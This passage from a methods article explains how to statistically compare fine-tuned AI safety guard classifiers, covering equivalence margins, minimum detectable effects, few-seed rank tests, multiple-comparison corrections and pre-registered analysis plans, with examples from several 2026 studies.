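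Alderete and colleagues say that the second test supplements rather than replaces the first, because they planned no test to compare the two verdicts. They wrote the plan for the second test after seeing the first result, but froze it before the new runs. The second verdict applies only to the encoder, since they didn't repeat the search for the decoder. At the original rates, full fine-tuning led on the decoder by 2.75 points with a classification head and by 2.65 with a written verdict, but both results were inconclusive.

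Their intervals include only seed error, so strictly they apply only to those 1,709 prompts. The second verdict would probably still hold if item error were included. Its interval would stay inside the margin if the standard error from items was below about 0.95 points. One guard's score has a standard error of 0.9 points, and the difference between two methods tested on the same prompts probably has a smaller one.

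### What carries over to a comparison with the base guard

This study compares two tuned arms, so its verdict of equivalence doesn't measure how much either method improves on its starting point. Before training, the encoder scored 51.5% and the decoder 48.0%, about what guessing would achieve. Full fine-tuning raised the encoder's score by 33 points, a gain large enough to show that training helped without a statistical test.

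The comparison with Ministral 3 8B, a larger model prompted to act as a guard, is closer to a real choice. The best trained guard, the fully fine-tuned encoder, does better than Ministral in the tuning domain and slightly better on ToxicChat, but worse on the other two tests.

| Test | Fully fine-tuned encoder minus prompted 8B |
|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, balanced accuracy | +7.8 |
| ToxicChat, balanced accuracy | +2.2 |
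| WildJailbreak, balanced accuracy | −8.1 |
| OR-Bench, share of harmless prompts flagged | +24.5 (more false alarms) |

This guard would fail the joint rule with a margin of 2 points. Its false-alarm rate on OR-Bench is at least 18 points higher even at the favourable end of the 95% interval. A different threshold wouldn't fix this. When Alderete and colleagues set the encoder's threshold to match the 8B model's recall, the encoder still flagged 30% of the harmless prompts, compared with under 3% for the 8B model.

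A team comparing a base guard with a fine-tuned one can copy most of the design. It can fix the margin in advance, run enough seeds for that margin, choose learning rates on validation data, and allow an inconclusive verdict. The standard error needs to change because both arms in this study varied between seeds, whereas a released base guard has a fixed score.

### The minimum detectable effect

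The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level it is about 2.8 standard errors, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the normal multipliers for 5% significance and 80% power. Against a fixed base, seed error alone gives

MDE ≈ 2.8 × s_d / √K

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences between seeds. Alderete and colleagues use 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) for two tuned arms with n seeds each. For the same precision, their design needs twice as many seeds per arm, and so four times as many training runs in total.

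More seeds can't reduce the error from the items. With both sources, the formula becomes

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(s_d²/K + SE_item²)

so the minimum detectable effect can't fall below about 2.8 × SE_item, however many guards the team trains.

| | Five seeds, no item error | Unlimited seeds, same items | Five seeds, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
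| D | 4.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Pooled, equal weights | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

On D, the team would usually miss a true loss of 4 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the normal multiplier of 2.8 applies when the standard deviation is known, and five runs estimate it poorly. For a t-test with five seeds, the multiplier is about 3.7.

To plan an equivalence test, the team can adapt Knopov and Shvai's formula to a fixed base. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires a standard error of at most m/2.93, where m is the margin. For the pooled effect and a margin of 2 points, this takes about 10 seeds counting only seed error, and about 28 including error from the current items. Showing non-inferiority on D requires a standard error of at most m/2.49, or 0.8 points, but D's current items alone contribute 1.7 points, so the team would need about 1,800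 prompts there even with unlimited seeds.

A small pilot makes these plans unreliable. For the image models, the estimate of 12 runs per method came from two runs of each, and its 95% interval ran from 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai suggest using an upper confidence limit for the pilot's variance instead of its point estimate, and planning at least five runs per method even if the formula gives fewer.

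Alderete and colleagues also report any difference smaller than the minimum detectable effect as a bound, meaning only an upper limit on its size. The LoRA encoder's lead of 5.75 points over the prompted 8B model was significant, but the minimum detectable effect was 5.81, so they reported the lead only as a bound. This rule is much stricter than a significance test, because a difference must reach 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. It guards against exaggerated findings from small studies, but it is a poor rule for detecting harm because it would let a team dismiss a significant loss on a protected benchmark.

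### Rank tests with five seeds

Teams that can't check whether scores are normally distributed can use a sign-flip test instead of a t-test. If fine-tuning had no effect and the differences were symmetric around zero, each seed's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The evaluator calculates the average difference for every possible combination of signs and counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

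Five seeds have 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations of gains and losses. The two most extreme are all gains and all losses, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same limit. On A, every guard gained at least 5 points and the t-test gives p below 0.001, but the other two tests cannot reach 0.05. With six seeds, the limit falls to 0.031. A one-sided test on five seeds can also reach 0.031, but it is valid only if the team chose the direction in advance.

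Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of seeds needed. If the team applies Holm's correction to four benchmarks, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0125, which takes at least eight seeds. A team that prefers these tests should therefore plan to run enough seeds, because with only five the tests can't reach significance however the guard performs.

### Many benchmarks and one primary result

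A study with many benchmarks, metrics and subgroups will produce some significant differences by chance. The usual remedy is to name one primary estimand, test it at the full 5% level, and correct the remaining tests as a group for multiple comparisons. A joint rule can serve as the primary test because it leads to a single claim.

Holm's correction suits a short list of claims where even one false positive would be a serious problem. For a longer list, such as 30 categories of harm being screened for further study, the team can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those it reports. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/n, where k is its position and n is the number of tests. It reports that result and all those before it.

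Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, show how much this can matter. They tested six models of EEG recordings (the brain's electrical activity) on five benchmarks. For each of the 30 model-benchmark pairs, they fine-tuned the pretrained model and a copy with random starting weights, using five seeds, and measured how much better the pretrained version did.

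| Criterion | Combinations out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Positive mean gain | 23 |
| 95% interval excludes zero | 9 (7 gains, 2 losses) |
| Significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction | 5 |

If pretraining made no difference anywhere, we would expect about 15 positive means and 1 or 2 intervals that exclude zero. The results suggest that pretraining often helps, but its effect is clear in only a few combinations. Results from one seed could also be misleading. On one benchmark, a model called LaBraM lost 0.060 with a single seed but gained 0.059 on average over five seeds.

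Jeon and colleagues call their study exploratory because they settled some of the rules and added some of the tasks after seeing the first results. A correction for multiple tests can't account for such choices, because it covers only the tests the evaluator chose to list.

Alderete and colleagues had the same problem. They planned a group of tests on output formats without a correction for multiple comparisons, then added the correction afterwards. One result was that training on reasons helped LoRA more than it helped full fine-tuning. This remained significant after Holm's correction over the 13 tests at the end of training, but not over all 40 tests, which included earlier stages of training. They treat it as moderate evidence.

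Correcting for multiple comparisons can be risky for protected benchmarks because it makes every difference harder to detect, including losses. A team could test 20 benchmarks, correct the results and report that no loss was significant. A non-inferiority test avoids this because the team has to show that a large loss is unlikely.

### Plans frozen before the runs

A written plan keeps these rules from being adjusted to fit the results. It should state the primary estimand and its weights, the margin for each benchmark, the number of seeds, the interval method, and how failed runs will be handled. It should also list the secondary tests and the correction for them.

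Alderete and colleagues froze the plan for their primary test on 22 September 2026, a week before the runs it covers. They left the words "Draft, not frozen" at the top of the file because any edit would have changed its hash. An outsider can rely on the date only if someone independent recorded the hash.

Their plan also recorded a wrong prediction, that LoRA would fall further behind as the guard had to write more, first a verdict and then a reason. The gap disappeared when the guard wrote a reason. The difference was −0.08 points, with a 90% interval of −1.25 to +1.08, which lies inside the margin. They hadn't planned to draw a conclusion about that pair, so they labelled the conclusion as added afterwards.

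One of their 26 corrections concerned a test that was meant to vary the text around each prompt. The software applied that text twice, so they dropped the results and recorded the error. Recording corrections lets readers judge whether a change fixed an error or was made to get a better result.

### Verdicts or intervals alone

Some researchers would leave out the verdict and report only the difference and its interval. In *BUDGETBENCH* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026), a language model answered 50 questions using either a full document or only the retrieved parts of it. Accuracy was 7 points lower with the retrieved parts, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −17 to +2. Rao and Jaggi conclude that the study doesn't settle whether accuracy differs, and warn that an interval that includes zero doesn't establish equivalence.

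The argument for this approach is that margins are partly arbitrary. In the first encoder test, margins of 1, 2 and 3 points gave three different verdicts from the same data. A one-word verdict such as "equivalent" also doesn't show how close the result was. With the interval, a hospital and a games company, which may tolerate different losses, can each apply their own margin.

Someone has to decide whether to release the guard. If the study sets no rule for that decision, people will often use a bad one, such as treating every interval that includes zero as proof that nothing changed. They can also choose a generous margin after seeing the result. Fixing the margin beforehand and basing the verdict on it makes both harder.

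Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the 90% interval with the margin, so that readers can see the decision, how much it depends on the margin, and the direction of any remaining difference. This seems the better practice for guards, with formal verdicts only for the primary test and the joint rule. For the running example, the team could write: "The average change over the four benchmarks was 0.0 points (90% interval −2.2 to +2.2, margin 2), which is inconclusive. The guard improved on A, but we could not rule out losses of more than 2 points on C and D."
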